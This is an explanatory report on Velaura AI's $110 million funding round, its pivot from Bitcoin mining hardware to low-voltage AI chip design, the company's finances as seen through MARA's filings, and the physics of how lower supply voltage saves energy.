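# Velaura AI's $110 million funding round and its low-power chip technology

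## What Velaura announced in August 2026

Velaura AI (2026) announced on 18 August 2026 that it had raised $110 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. The semiconductor company, based in Santa Clara, California, designs circuits that let AI chips do the same calculations on less electricity. Until March 2026 it was called Auradine and mainly built Bitcoin mining machines, which repeat one calculation trillions of times a second, in competition with other machines, to earn newly issued coins. Velaura AI (2026) announced the new name on 3 March. Later that month the company launched Titan Core, a package of low-voltage circuit designs, design software and engineering services for companies that develop their own AI chips.

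Velaura most wants to sell to hyperscalers, the handful of very large cloud-computing companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It argues that these companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI data centres and then waiting a long time for the electricity to run them. A chip that did the same work on fewer watts would let them run more computing on the same grid connection. Velaura is also interested in physical AI, the industry's term for AI that runs robots, drones and other machines, where batteries and heat limit how much computing is possible.

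### The round and its investors

Seligman Ventures led the round. Capricorn Investment Group joined as a new investor, and six existing shareholders put in more money: Mayfield, Maverick Silicon, the Bitcoin miner MARA, Premji Invest, Samsung Catalyst Fund and StepStone Group. Jayaprakash reported the same sum, valuation and lead investor for Reuters that day, but named fewer existing backers.

Velaura calls the round a Series A, the usual name for a young company's first large sale of shares to professional investors. The name is odd here because the company had already raised several rounds as Auradine. In the release, Velaura did not disclose its exact valuation, its revenue or the size of the stake the investors bought.

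Accounts differ on whether the round had one new investor or two. Velaura's release, as it stood on 18 August, named only Capricorn as new. Jayaprakash and The Energy Mag's *Velaura AI Raises $110M After Auradine Rebrand, Bitcoin Miner Pivot* did the same. A day later, The Next Web's *Velaura raises $110mn to sell AI chips that cut the power bill* added Prosperity7 Ventures and attributed the addition to the company. On 20 August, Gad (2026) reported in *Aramco’s Prosperity7 Ventures invests in Velaura AI’s $110mn Series A round* that Prosperity7 had announced its own participation. Prosperity7 is a $3 billion fund of Aramco Ventures, the investment arm of the Saudi oil company. Gad's list of the other investors, which follows Velaura's official statement, matches the original release. MENA Startup Digest's *Prosperity7 Invests in Velaura AI’s $110M Series A at $1B+ Valuation* gives LinkedIn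 as its source.

Prosperity7 very probably took part in the round. Velaura may have added the fund after the first release went out, or the news may have come through LinkedIn and direct contact with reporters. There does not seem to be a revised release on Velaura's site or a statement on Prosperity7's. The total is $110 million with or without Prosperity7, so the discrepancy affects only who owns part of the company.

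Velaura says it will use the money to develop and commercialise its AI products faster, including Titan Core. It also plans to hire engineers and customer-facing staff, and to work more closely with partners and customers. It did not say how it would divide the money between data centres and robots.

### What the company sells

Velaura does not plan to sell AI chips of its own, The Next Web reported. In AI, it mainly licenses a way of designing them, for an upfront fee plus a royalty that depends on how much power the customer saves. The finished hardware listed on its website is Teraflux, its line of Bitcoin-mining equipment. The headlines were therefore slightly misleading. The one on the same Next Web article described Velaura as raising money to sell AI chips, and SiliconANGLE's *Velaura AI raises $110M to develop power-efficient AI chips* (2026) introduced the company as a developer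 of such chips.

These chips are accelerators, which do the bulk arithmetic of AI models much faster than a general-purpose processor can. A familiar example is the GPU, which is found in the graphics cards of gaming computers and, in larger versions, in AI data centres. Some cloud companies also design their own accelerators. Velaura's papers use "XPU" to mean any accelerator.

Velaura's mining chips are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are designed for one task. An ASIC does that task faster than a general-purpose chip but is of no use for others. A Bitcoin ASIC is about as specialized as a chip can be, whereas an AI accelerator has to run many different models and move large amounts of data in and out of memory.

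Designing either kind of chip involves a long chain of steps, and Velaura works in the later part of the chain. The process resembles ordering a prefabricated house:

1. The customer writes a description of what the chip's logic must do at each tick of its clock. Engineers call this the RTL, for register-transfer level. It corresponds to the brief for the house: three bedrooms, a kitchen next to the dining room, and nothing yet about walls or windows.
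2. Engineers, with the help of software, turn that description into an assembly of cells. As SiliconANGLE explains, a cell is a set of transistors with one specific job, such as storing bits. The cell library is the catalogue of ready-made cells, like the house-builder's catalogue of wall panels and window frames.
3. The engineers place every cell and draw every wire between them. The result is the layout, usually a GDS file, from which a factory (a "foundry" in the trade) makes the silicon. It is the drawing that the builders take to the site.

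Velaura's work begins after the first step. According to Velaura AI's *Low Power AI Compute*, the product page for Titan Core, the customer supplies its RTL and its priorities, such as area and power. Velaura applies its own low-voltage cell libraries and software, then returns a finished layout for one manufacturing process. The logic stays the same and only its physical form changes. GamesBeat's *Velaura AI reveals chip design and IP platform with 2X less power* describes the package as an "upfront design service and licensable IP", where IP (intellectual property) means circuit designs that one company licenses to another.

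A data-centre operator therefore can't buy Titan Core and compare its electricity use with that of a competitor's chip. Someone first has to design an accelerator around it, have a foundry manufacture the accelerator and put it into use. Velaura's plans for robots and drones are less definite. In the August release, the company said only that it was extending its low-power architecture to them.

### The central claim

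Velaura states its main result in terms of power, and much of the coverage uses power and energy interchangeably. Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total it uses over time, which utilities bill in kilowatt-hours. A 2,000-watt kettle that boils in about three minutes uses only 0.1 kilowatt-hour. *AI Compute's Next Frontier* (Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a 1,000-watt accelerator that runs continuously for three years, which uses about 26,000 kilowatt-hours. Gupta, who is Velaura's co-founder and president, expects to save at least 250 watts on such a chip, which would come to roughly 6,600 kilowatt-hours over the three years.

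Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is matrix multiplication, which combines tables of numbers by multiplying and adding their entries. Suppose one household buys two loaves of bread and three litres of milk, and another buys one loaf and four litres. One shop charges $2 for a loaf and $1 for a litre, and a second charges $3 and 50 cents. Multiplying each quantity by its price and adding the results shows that the first household pays $7.00 at the first shop or $7.50 at the second, while the other household pays $6.00 or $5.00. This turns a table of quantities and a table of prices into a table of bills, using eight multiplications and four additions. Language models do the same with tables that have thousands of rows and columns, many times for every answer. An accelerator therefore contains a very large number of copies of the same small multiply-and-add circuit, so improving that circuit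 can make a big difference.

The last term, performance per watt, is the number of calculations a chip does each second for each watt it draws. For comparison, an LED bulb gives about as much light from 9 watts as an old filament bulb gave from 60, so its performance per watt is between six and seven times higher.

Velaura says that Titan Core cuts the power used by an accelerator's arithmetic circuits to between a quarter and a half of what it was, with the same number of calculations per second. It does this by running those circuits at a lower supply voltage than accelerators normally use. Velaura says it has already shipped more than 30 million Bitcoin mining chips that use the underlying methods.

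In its release, Velaura claimed a two- to fourfold power reduction only for mathematical operations. Some of the August coverage could suggest a larger saving. The Next Web's summary said the technology cut "the power AI uses" by two to four times, and MENA Startup Digest compared it with conventional chips in general. An accelerator also uses power for memory and moving data, which Titan Core's arithmetic circuits do not reduce. Gupta says arithmetic accounts for 40 to 70 percent of the chip's power, depending on the workload. For the chip as a whole, Velaura claims a power reduction of "up to" two times.

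In the release, Velaura called the 30 million chips ASICs and did not mention Bitcoin in connection with them. GamesBeat, which interviewed Gupta at the March launch, traces the technique to the company's mining business. Shipments on that scale are decent evidence that Velaura can get low-voltage circuits manufactured in volume, but much weaker evidence of how much power an AI accelerator would save, because none of those chips is an AI accelerator. Velaura has not publicly named an accelerator in production that contains Titan Core.

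### Who said what

Nearly all of the technical claims trace back to Velaura, including several that reached readers through other people's mouths.

| Statement | Who made it | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| $110 million, valuation above $1 billion, use of the money | Velaura | Its August release; Jayaprakash reported the same for Reuters |
| Two to four times better performance per watt for arithmetic; more than 30 million ASICs | Velaura | Its August release and Gupta's March post |
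| Royalty on saved power; talks with three of the four largest cloud companies | Rajiv Khemani, chief executive, to Reuters | The Next Web, citing Reuters |
| "Measurable efficiency gains and commercial validation" | Dipender Saluja of Capricorn, an investor | Velaura's August release |
| The 30 million chips helped to give "strong conviction" to invest | Umesh Padval of Seligman, the lead investor | Velaura's August release |
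| The approach "has the potential to improve performance per watt" | Patrick Moorhead, analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy | Velaura's August release |
| Titan Core is "a pragmatic solution" | Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis | A statement for the March launch, in GamesBeat |

Reuters is a good source for the terms of the deal, but it did not test the technology, and it relied on Khemani for the business model and the cloud talks. Saluja and Padval may well have seen measurements that the public hasn't, since investors usually ask for them before committing money. But neither published any, both have a stake in the company's success, and Padval's figure of 30 million comes from Velaura. Their statements are evidence that the company persuaded them, which counts for something, but they don't independently confirm the power saving.

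The investors also emphasized physical AI, which covers robots and other machines. Padval called Velaura his firm's first investment in physical AI, and Mayfield used the term in the title of *Velaura AI Raises $110M to Power the Physical AI Era* (2026). However, Velaura's August figure for performance per watt is about AI accelerators, and the release contains no measurement from a robot or a drone. At least part of the investors' enthusiasm is for a market in which the company has so far published very little.

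Moorhead's comments are more useful, although Velaura chose which of them to print. In August he wrote that the approach "could" help with costs and heat. In March he had credited Velaura with a real production record, which he thought separated Titan Core from "a whiteboard exercise", but he had also said more explicitly that data centres would benefit only if the efficiency gains held up "under independent validation".

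## From Bitcoin miners to a $1 billion AI company

Rajiv Khemani, Barun Kar and Patrick Xu founded Velaura, then called Auradine, in early 2022. Khemani had worked at three start-ups that larger companies bought. Intel paid $225 million for NetBoost in 1999, and Marvell later paid $6 billion for Cavium and more than $1.2 billion for Innovium. Kar and Xu had each spent more than a decade at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Their record helped them raise $81 million in a poor market for start-ups, according to The Block's *Auradine raises $81 million to build 'next-generation web infrastructure'* (2023).

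When Auradine announced itself in May 2023, it described its business as web infrastructure, not Bitcoin. CoinDesk (2023) listed energy-efficient chips, AI tools and zero-knowledge proofs (a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it) among the company's projects. But in a news report that the crypto exchange Binance reposted, an Auradine spokesperson confirmed that $35.5 million of the funding round came from the Bitcoin miner Marathon Digital, now called MARA. That was half of the $71 million that Auradine raised by selling shares. The round also included a $10 million credit line. Marathon's chief executive, Fred Thiel, sat on Auradine's board.

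### Why mining rewards low-power chips

A Bitcoin mining machine adds a number to a batch of recent transactions and runs the result through a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any data into a short string of digits that looks random. If the string falls below a target, the machine's owner wins newly issued coins. Otherwise the machine changes the number and tries again. Each attempt is one hash. Failed attempts bring the machine no closer to success, so a miner's expected income depends on its share of all the hashes that miners worldwide are computing.

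The running cost of a ticket is mostly electricity. Auradine's AH3880, a water-cooled machine that it launched in March 2025, can make 600 trillion hashes a second. It uses 14.5 joules for each trillion, according to TheEnergyMag's *Auradine Raises $153M in Series C to Expand Beyond Bitcoin Chips*. A joule is one watt for one second, so the machine's power is:

600 trillion hashes per second × 14.5 joules per trillion hashes = 8,700 watts, or 8.7 kilowatts

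The AH3880 draws 8.7 kilowatts, a little more than four kettles boiling continuously. It is a complete machine, although SiliconANGLE's August 2026 report on the funding round called it a "crypto processor", which suggests a single chip. The outlet's *Auradine raises $153M to develop bitcoin mining and AI networking hardware* (2025) had correctly described it as a system with a motherboard, metal plates that carry heat away, and custom silicon made on a 3-nanometre process. The 600 trillion hashes and 8.7 kilowatts are figures for the whole machine, so they aren't comparable with those for one AI accelerator.

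An AH3880 running all year would use about 76,000 kilowatt-hours. At 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate MARA reported for the second quarter of 2026, the electricity would cost about $3,050. A rival machine that computed as many hashes but used 29 joules per trillion would earn the same amount of bitcoin and cost twice as much to run.

This difference can decide whether mining is profitable. MARA's *Shareholder Letter Q2 2026* (2026) reports that purchased energy cost $38,690 for each coin the company mined at its own sites. MARA also valued its 35,577 coins at about $2.1 billion at the end of June, or roughly $59,000 each. At that price, electricity cost about two-thirds of a coin's value, before machines, buildings or staff. Cutting the joules per hash by a tenth would have saved MARA nearly $3,900 a coin.

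About every four years, Bitcoin halves the number of new coins in each reward, most recently in April 2024, when it fell from 6.25 to 3.125. A machine's income in coins immediately halves, but its electricity bill stays the same. Miners also lose income whenever competitors switch on more machines, because their share of the total shrinks. They can't control any of this, but they can find cheaper power or buy machines that need fewer joules per hash. Companies that design mining chips therefore have a very strong reason to learn how to run circuits on as little energy as possible.

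### Teraflux, AuraLinks and the spin-offs

Auradine sold its mining machines under the name Teraflux. It began sending test units of an early model, the AT1500, to selected customers in the last quarter of 2023, according to TheEnergyMag's *US Bitcoin Miner Maker Auradine Raises $80M in Series B* (2024). By April 2024 it had $80 million of orders and said it was pursuing more than $200 million of further business. It raised $80 million in a Series B round that month, shortly before the halving.

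Auradine's mining machines were designed in the United States, which gave them a political selling point in addition to their technical one. Two Asian manufacturers, Bitmain and MicroBT, dominated the market, and American miners were worried about tariffs on Chinese equipment. By April 2025 more than 40 data-centre operators were using Auradine's machines, and a month later the company was also offering bare chips, reference designs and mining containers, as The Energy Mag reported.

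Mining was still the main business at that point. Khemani told The Block that mining machines were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $150 million (*Bitcoin miner manufacturer Auradine raises $153 million in Series C funding*, 2025). He expected the company to become profitable before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization within a few quarters.

Auradine had also started to move into AI, but with a different product from the one it sells now. In December 2024 it announced AuraLinks, a technology for moving data between AI servers, and in April 2025 it set up a separate unit called AuraLinks AI to develop it. Engineers from Cisco, Juniper and Broadcom were designing a chip that would link graphics cards into clusters, and the company promised up to five times the performance of earlier hardware. Experience with this kind of networking is of limited help with Titan Core,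 which concerns the arithmetic inside accelerators rather than the traffic between them.

Two other companies grew out of Auradine. It started Aurascape AI, which makes AI cybersecurity tools, in 2023, and Aurascape had become a separate company by April 2025. Khemani, Velaura's chief executive, co-founded Aurascape. GamesBeat names Upscale AI as the second company and Kar as its chief executive. The AuraLinks work may well have gone with him, which would help explain why Auradine went from more than 100 employees in April 2025, when it planned to hire more, to 85 as Velaura in March 2026.

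### The Bitcoin slump and the new name

The price of Bitcoin fell by about a third in the first half of 2026. Dividing the value of MARA's holdings by the number of coins, both from its accounts, gives about $87,500 a coin at the end of 2025, $68,200 at the end of March 2026 and $59,000 at the end of June. Customers for mining machines had less money and less reason to buy, and GamesBeat attributes Auradine's change of direction to the downturn.

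Auradine renamed itself Velaura AI on 3 March 2026, during the slump. The same day, it announced that Manu Gulati was joining as chief development officer, in charge of AI architecture, hardware and software. Gulati had designed chips at Apple and Google and co-founded Nuvia, a processor company that Qualcomm bought for about $1.4 billion. His hiring is significant because he has led the design of complicated processors for mass-market devices. A mining chip repeats one simple calculation, and Auradine's earlier leaders were best known for networking and security. Velaura AI also appointed Aditya Grover, a UCLA professor and co-founder of the AI company Inception, as an adviser. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, sits on its board.

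In about four years, the company described itself as a builder of web infrastructure, then of mining machines, then of AI networks, before moving to a fourth market. Its engineering has changed less than its sales pitch. Auradine needed low-power circuits to sell any mining machines, so it did not invent the technique to follow the AI trend. However, it publicly launched the AI product built on that technique only five months before the August round, so investors had little commercial history to go on.

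### MARA as customer and shareholder

Velaura is a private company and publishes no accounts. MARA is listed on Nasdaq and must disclose its dealings with companies it partly owns, so its filings are the best outside evidence about Velaura's finances.

MARA valued its holding in Velaura and "certain spun-off entities" at $85.4 million on 31 March, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter. Part of that sum covers stakes in companies that no longer have anything to do with Titan Core, but MARA did not publish a breakdown.

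The $85.4 million is a carrying value, the amount recorded in MARA's books, and it can differ a lot from what the shares would sell for. Velaura's shares have no market price, so MARA starts from what it paid, writes the value down if something has gone badly wrong, and otherwise changes it only when Velaura sells similar shares at a price MARA can observe. That last happened in February 2025, when MARA bought another $20 million of Auradine shares, converted an earlier $1.2 million investment into shares, and raised the book value of the shares it already owned by $14.6 million to match the new price.

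The figure for March 2026 therefore reflects a price set before the Bitcoin slump and the move to AI chips. The August round gave MARA a newer price. If the new shares are similar enough to those MARA holds, accounting rules require it to adjust the figure up or down in its accounts for the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. That adjustment would be more informative than the headline valuation because it would show how the value of an early shareholder's individual shares had changed.

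MARA was also a major customer. It had previously bought its machines almost entirely from Bitmain. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025 reports that it paid Auradine $84.5 million in advance for products in 2024 and $136.7 million in 2025.

MARA, Velaura's biggest known customer, paid it nothing in the first quarter of 2026 and had no further commitment to buy. MARA made no payments to any supplier for mining equipment that quarter. It also took a $41.8 million charge on mining activities it was closing as it moved money and staff towards AI. So it probably didn't stop buying because of any particular complaint about Teraflux.

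MARA's double role as customer and shareholder makes its earlier orders harder to interpret. A shareholder with a board seat has a reason to support the company even when another supplier's machine is slightly better or cheaper. MARA did take delivery of the machines, and it is unlikely to have spent more than $200 million on equipment it thought was poor. But orders from a customer with no stake would be better evidence that Teraflux could beat Bitmain on its merits.

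### How much Auradine sold in 2025

GamesBeat reported that the company had revenue of "close to $70 million" in 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with MARA's accounts. TheEnergyMag's *Auradine Shipped $73M Worth of Bitcoin Miners to MARA in H1 2025* found that MARA alone bought $73.3 million of miners in the first six months, with all orders fulfilled by the end of June.

The full-year figures make the gap much wider. MARA reported how much it had paid for but not yet received at the start and end of the year, which is enough to work out the deliveries:

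| MARA's purchases from Auradine | $ million |
|---|---|
| Paid for but not yet delivered at the end of 2024 | 40.7 |
| Plus: paid during 2025 | 136.7 |
| Minus: paid for but not yet delivered at the end of 2025 | 2.1 |
| Delivered during 2025 | 175.3 |

By the same method, deliveries in the first half of 2025 were about $114 million. TheEnergyMag's figure of $73.3 million covers only what MARA paid in those six months and leaves out machines it had paid for in 2024.

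Timing differences can't explain the discrepancy. A supplier and its customer may record the same delivery in different quarters, but almost nothing was outstanding at the end of 2025, so Velaura had no $100 million backlog to count in 2026. Deliveries of $175 million also fit the annual rate of more than $150 million that Khemani gave in April 2025, while the $70 million figure does not.

GamesBeat's $70 million figure may be the revenue for 2024. MARA received at least $43.8 million of products that year, and sales to other customers could have brought the total to around $70 million. The figure may also be $170 million with a digit dropped, or the company may have defined revenue more narrowly. These are guesses that only Velaura could confirm, but its 2025 revenue was very probably well above $70 million.

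The higher figure is partly bad news for Velaura. If MARA bought $175 million of products in a year when Velaura's total sales were near that level, it accounted for most of those sales, and its purchases disappeared in early 2026. Investors in the August round were probably buying into a company that had lost most of its income and had barely begun to earn any from its new business.

### Four rounds and two Series As

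Auradine and Velaura have announced four rounds of funding:

| Announced | Name | Total | Shares and debt | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Series A | $81 million | $71 million in shares, $10 million credit line | Celesta Capital and Mayfield | Above $500 million, according to a source of The Block |
| April 2024 | Series B | $80 million | $60 million in shares, $20 million debt | Not announced | Not disclosed |
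| April 2025 | Series C | $153 million | $138 million in shares, $15 million debt | StepStone Group | Not disclosed |
| August 2026 | Series A | $110 million | Not disclosed | Seligman Ventures | Above $1 billion |
| **Total** | | **$424 million** | | | |

The split for 2024 comes from The Block's *Bitcoin miner manufacturer Auradine raises $80 million Series B ahead of halving*. The first three rounds included $45 million of borrowing, so investors have paid at most $379 million for shares. The company raised the first round earlier than its announcement suggests. Its law firm, Goodwin, dates that round to 2022 in *Auradine Raises $80 Million in Series B Financing* (2024), and Khemani told The Block that it closed before the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

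Start-ups normally letter their funding rounds in order. Each round usually creates a new class of preferred shares, called Series A, Series B and so on, with its own price and its own rights if the company is sold or fails. The letter also roughly indicates how far along the company is. A company raising a Series A has typically finished a first product and is looking for customers, while one raising a Series C or D is usually expanding a business that already works. Companies can legally call a round whatever they like.

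Velaura has not explained why it went back to Series A, as The Energy Mag noted. One possibility is a recapitalisation, in which a company simplifies its structure by exchanging its old classes of shares for new ones. Companies sometimes do this when business has gone badly, and early investors can lose much of what they had. Another possibility is that the AI business is now in a new legal entity. The simplest explanation is marketing, since "Series A" sounds like a young AI company and "Series D" would have reminded people of the mining years.

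Velaura probably restarted its round lettering for marketing reasons, perhaps combined with some reorganisation around the spin-offs. MARA's filing treats Velaura AI, Inc. as the old Auradine, Inc. under another name, which counts against a new entity. MARA also kept its holding at $85.4 million at the end of March, and it would have had to write that down if a recapitalisation had already wiped out much of its value. Neither point rules out a change between April and August. But Velaura had been presenting itself as a new company since March, when it gave Gulati the title of co-founder four years after the actual founding and made Grover a "founding advisor". Restarting the lettering is consistent with that. Readers who go by the label will miss the $314 million that the company had already raised.

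### What a valuation above $1 billion means

A start-up's valuation is the price of one newly sold share multiplied by its total number of shares, so nobody paid $1 billion for Velaura AI. If the valuation the company announced includes the new $110 million, as the wording suggests, and investors spent all of that money on new shares, they received at most 11 percent of the company.

The multiplication treats all shares as equally valuable, but they usually aren't. Preferred shares commonly carry the right to get the investor's money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If the August shares have that right and another company later buys Velaura for only $200 million, the August investors could take their full $110 million first, instead of the $22 million that an 11 percent share would give them. This protection makes a high price per share easier for investors to accept, and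 it makes the older, less protected shares worth less than the headline figure implies. Velaura has not published its terms.

The valuation shows that professional investors were willing to pay that price. Seligman Ventures matters somewhat here because existing shareholders who lead a round have an interest in setting a high price for what they already own. *Seligman Ventures debuts with $500 million and a new model* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported the firm's launch in February 2026, so it can't have taken part in the Auradine rounds. But investors in start-ups expect many of their companies to fail and a few to pay for the rest, so a fund can sensibly back a technology it thinks will probably disappoint.

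Growth since the first round also looks less dramatic once new investment is subtracted. The valuation rose from above $500 million to above $1 billion, but investors put in up to $308 million for new shares, which automatically raised it. If both valuations were only slightly above those round numbers, about $190 million of the increase over nearly four years reflects the company's progress. The true amount could be much larger, because both valuations are given only as minimums and the spin-offs took some value out of the company. Bitcoin News wrote about a $1 billion valuation target in April 2024, so the company seems to have reached it later than its chief executive hoped.

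Other chip start-ups raised money at a wide range of valuations in 2026. SiMa.ai, which makes chips for physical AI, raised $150 million in September at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Physical AI custom chip startup SiMa.ai raises $150M at $1.45B valuation*). Etched, which sells hardware for running finished AI models, had doubled its valuation to $21 billion by August, The Next Web reported. That was up to 21 times Velaura's valuation, which was not extraordinary by the year's standards.

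Oxmiq is closer to Velaura in how it plans to make money. It licenses its designs to chip makers and does not sell chips itself (Dina, 2026, *Raja Koduri’s Oxmiq raises $35m to rent out AI chip design*). It raised $35 million in July, bringing its total to $60 million, according to Intel Capital's *OXMIQ Raises $35 Million to Scale OxCore Architecture*. Samsung Catalyst Fund co-led that round and also invested in Velaura's. A licensing company doesn't have to pay for manufacturing or inventory, so it should need less money than Etched. Velaura has raised about seven times as much as Oxmiq, but it spent much of that on a hardware business it is now moving away from.

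All of these rounds came before chip shares fell sharply in the autumn. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Velaura is private, so its valuation will remain "more than $1 billion" until it sells shares again, even if nobody would now pay that much. A fall as large as the index's would reduce a $1 billion valuation to $750 million. That estimate is crude because the index consists of large companies with established sales, and a young company that depends on a future market could easily have lost more.

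Private investors were still backing chip companies, however. In late November, only nine months after raising $250 million, the Dutch firm Axelera was in talks to raise another $400 million, according to *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M* (Dina, 2026). Those talks could fail or lead to a lower price than Axelera wants, whereas Velaura closed its round before the fall. Velaura raised about $1.3 million for each of the 85 employees it had in March, so it can probably wait some time before raising more, unless it hires very quickly or has to pay for expensive test chips.

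## How lower voltage saves energy

Velaura's mining machines and its AI product both save energy by running at lower voltage. The energy a digital circuit uses per operation falls with the square of the supply voltage, so a modest cut in voltage saves a lot of energy. Lower voltage also slows the circuit down, and the hard part of a product like Titan Core is recovering that speed.

### Charging and discharging one gate

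A transistor in a digital chip is a switch, and the part that turns it on or off is called the gate. The gate is a tiny conductor with a thin insulating layer between it and the rest of the transistor. Two conductors with an insulator between them make a capacitor, which stores electric charge. A circuit sends a 1 to the next transistor by charging that transistor's gate, and the wire leading to it, to the supply voltage, and sends a 0 by draining the charge from both.

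The charge on a full gate is C × V, where C is the capacitance (how much charge the gate and wire hold per volt) and V is the supply voltage. The power supply delivers all of that charge at voltage V, so filling the gate takes CV² of energy. Half of this energy turns into heat as the gate fills, and the other half turns into heat when the circuit drains the gate. Voltage is squared because raising it puts more charge on the gate and means each unit of charge takes more energy to deliver.

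For a whole circuit, the dynamic power is:

P = αCV²f

- P is the power in watts.
- α is the switching activity, the average fraction of clock ticks on which the capacitance fills and drains once.
- C is the total capacitance of the gates and wires, in farads.
- V is the supply voltage.
- f is the clock frequency, the number of ticks per second.

Suppose a circuit has a billion gates of one femtofarad each, or a millionth of a farad in total. It runs at 0.75 volts with a 2-gigahertz clock, and a tenth of the gates charge and discharge each clock cycle. Its dynamic power is 0.1 × 0.000001 × 0.75² × 2,000,000,000, or about 113 watts.

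Halving the clock speed would halve the power a circuit uses for switching, but the circuit would also do half as much work, so each operation would use as much energy as before. To save energy per operation, a designer has to reduce the capacitance, the voltage or the amount of unnecessary switching. New manufacturing processes still reduce the capacitance, but the voltage has effectively stopped falling, according to *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026). A company that could lower the voltage further would therefore resume the voltage reductions that the industry used to get with every new process.

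Under the square law, lowering the voltage from 0.75 volts to about 0.53 volts halves the energy, and lowering it to 0.375 volts quarters it. Velaura's claimed two- to fourfold saving corresponds to that range if nothing else about the circuit changes.

The voltages Velaura has mentioned are compatible with this. Gupta told GamesBeat that the usual voltage is about 0.75 volts and that the company's mining chips went down to around the threshold voltage, "below 300 millivolts". His own article says Velaura protects circuits against errors at 0.3 to 0.5 volts. Under the square law, energy use is 2.25 times lower at 0.5 volts than at 0.75 volts, and 6.25 times lower at 0.3 volts. Velaura claims a saving of less than 6.25 times for AI, so its AI circuits probably run at a higher voltage than its mining chips, but it has not published that voltage.

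### The loss of speed

A transistor begins to switch on properly at its threshold voltage, Vt. Above that point, its current depends on the margin between the supply voltage and the threshold. Lowering the supply eats into this margin, so the current gets weaker and takes longer to fill the next gate. The next gate also needs less charge, but the current falls faster than the charge does. A common model of the highest clock frequency a circuit can reach is:

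f ∝ (V − Vt)ⁿ / V

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and n is a constant that depends on the type of transistor. Textbooks usually call this constant α, but it is unrelated to the α in the power equation, which stands for switching activity.

This example uses a threshold of 0.3 volts and an exponent of 1.3, which are plausible values for a modern transistor but not Velaura's. The formula gives 0.45^1.3 / 0.75 = 0.472 at 0.75 volts and 0.2^1.3 / 0.5 = 0.247 at 0.5 volts. Cutting the voltage by a third therefore reduces the speed to 52 percent of its original value.

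The classic remedy for the slower clock is to build a second copy of the circuit. Two copies at 0.5 volts, each running at half the original clock speed, match the output of one copy at 0.75 volts, and each operation uses 44 percent as much energy. Matrix multiplication suits this remedy very well because each entry in the result is a separate sum, so different copies can compute different entries independently.

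| Supply voltage | Switching energy per operation | Speed of one copy | Copies needed for the original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 volts | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.53 volts | 50% | 59% | 1.7 |
| 0.50 volts | 44% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 0.40 volts | 28% | 27% | 3.8 |
| 0.375 volts | 25% | 19% | 5.1 |

The two ends of Velaura's range are very different engineering problems. In this example, halving the energy takes less than twice as many circuits, while quartering it takes about five times as many.

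The last rows are rough estimates because the model becomes unreliable near the threshold. At 0.3 volts it gives a speed of zero, but real transistors still conduct a little current below their threshold. The result also depends heavily on small differences between transistors. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.25 volts in the same formula reduces the number of copies required at 0.375 volts from five to three.

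### Leakage and the voltage of minimum energy

Transistors also leak current when they aren't switching. Pinckney, Dreslinski and colleagues (2013), in *Limits of Parallelism and Boosting in Dim Silicon*, write the total energy of a task as:

E = CV² + I × V × T

The first term is the switching energy. In the second, I is the leakage current and T is the time the task takes. Lowering the voltage shrinks the first term but makes the task slower, so the circuit leaks for longer. At some voltage the extra leakage cancels the saving, and lowering the voltage further increases the total energy used.

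Suppose leakage accounts for 10 percent of the energy per operation in the illustrative circuit at 0.75 volts, and the leakage current stays constant. Energy per operation then falls to 53 percent of its original value at 0.5 volts, reaches a minimum of about 46 percent near 0.41 volts, and rises to 57 percent by 0.35 volts. Lowering the voltage can therefore reduce energy per operation by a factor of about 2.2 at most. Adding copies of the circuit doesn't raise this limit, because each copy leaks too.

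This example is somewhat pessimistic for an AI accelerator. Leakage current usually falls a little with the voltage, and a busy circuit does more useful switching for every second that it leaks. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that good software keeps the matrix circuits in NVIDIA's GPUs active for about 95 percent of clock ticks on large multiplications.

Near-threshold circuits run at or slightly above the threshold voltage, and sub-threshold circuits run below it. *Near-Threshold Computing* (Dreslinski, Wieckowski and colleagues, 2010) explains why near-threshold circuits are much more practical. With the manufacturing processes of that time, lowering the voltage from 1.1 volts to between 0.4 and 0.5 volts cut energy use to roughly a tenth and made a circuit about ten times slower. Lowering it below the threshold only halved the remaining energy use, but made the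 circuit another 50 to 100 times slower. That speed is acceptable in wristwatches and hearing aids, which were among the few products to use sub-threshold circuits.

Whether a given voltage counts as near-threshold depends on the transistor. The small processors in *Optimizing Energy Efficiency in Subthreshold RISC-V Cores* (2025) run at 0.3 volts, which is below the threshold for their old 130-nanometre process. Velaura's mining chips ran at about that voltage or lower, but it is unclear from Gupta's description, "around threshold", whether that was above or below their threshold.

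### Where the idea came from

The idea of using more hardware at a lower voltage dates back to at least the early 1990s, when researchers at Berkeley wanted to build InfoPad, a portable terminal with speech recognition, video and pen input, and found that it would need an unreasonably heavy battery. Chandrakasan, Sheng and Brodersen went back to the basic causes of power use and published *Low-power CMOS Digital Design* in April 1992. They treated the supply voltage as a design choice, lowering it and using parallel hardware to make up for the lost speed. Their first audiences were very sceptical, but according to *A JSSC Classic Paper* (2003), a retrospective on the work, the approach improved energy use about tenfold without reducing performance.

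Vesterbacka, in *Low Power Electronics*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces an example from a later article by Chandrakasan and Brodersen. All four designs produce the same number of results per second:

| Design | Supply voltage | Area | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 volts | 1 | 1 |
| Two parallel copies | 2.9 volts | 3.4 | 0.36 |
| Pipelined | 2.9 volts | 1.3 | 0.39 |
| Parallel and pipelined | 2 volts | 3.7 | 0.20 |

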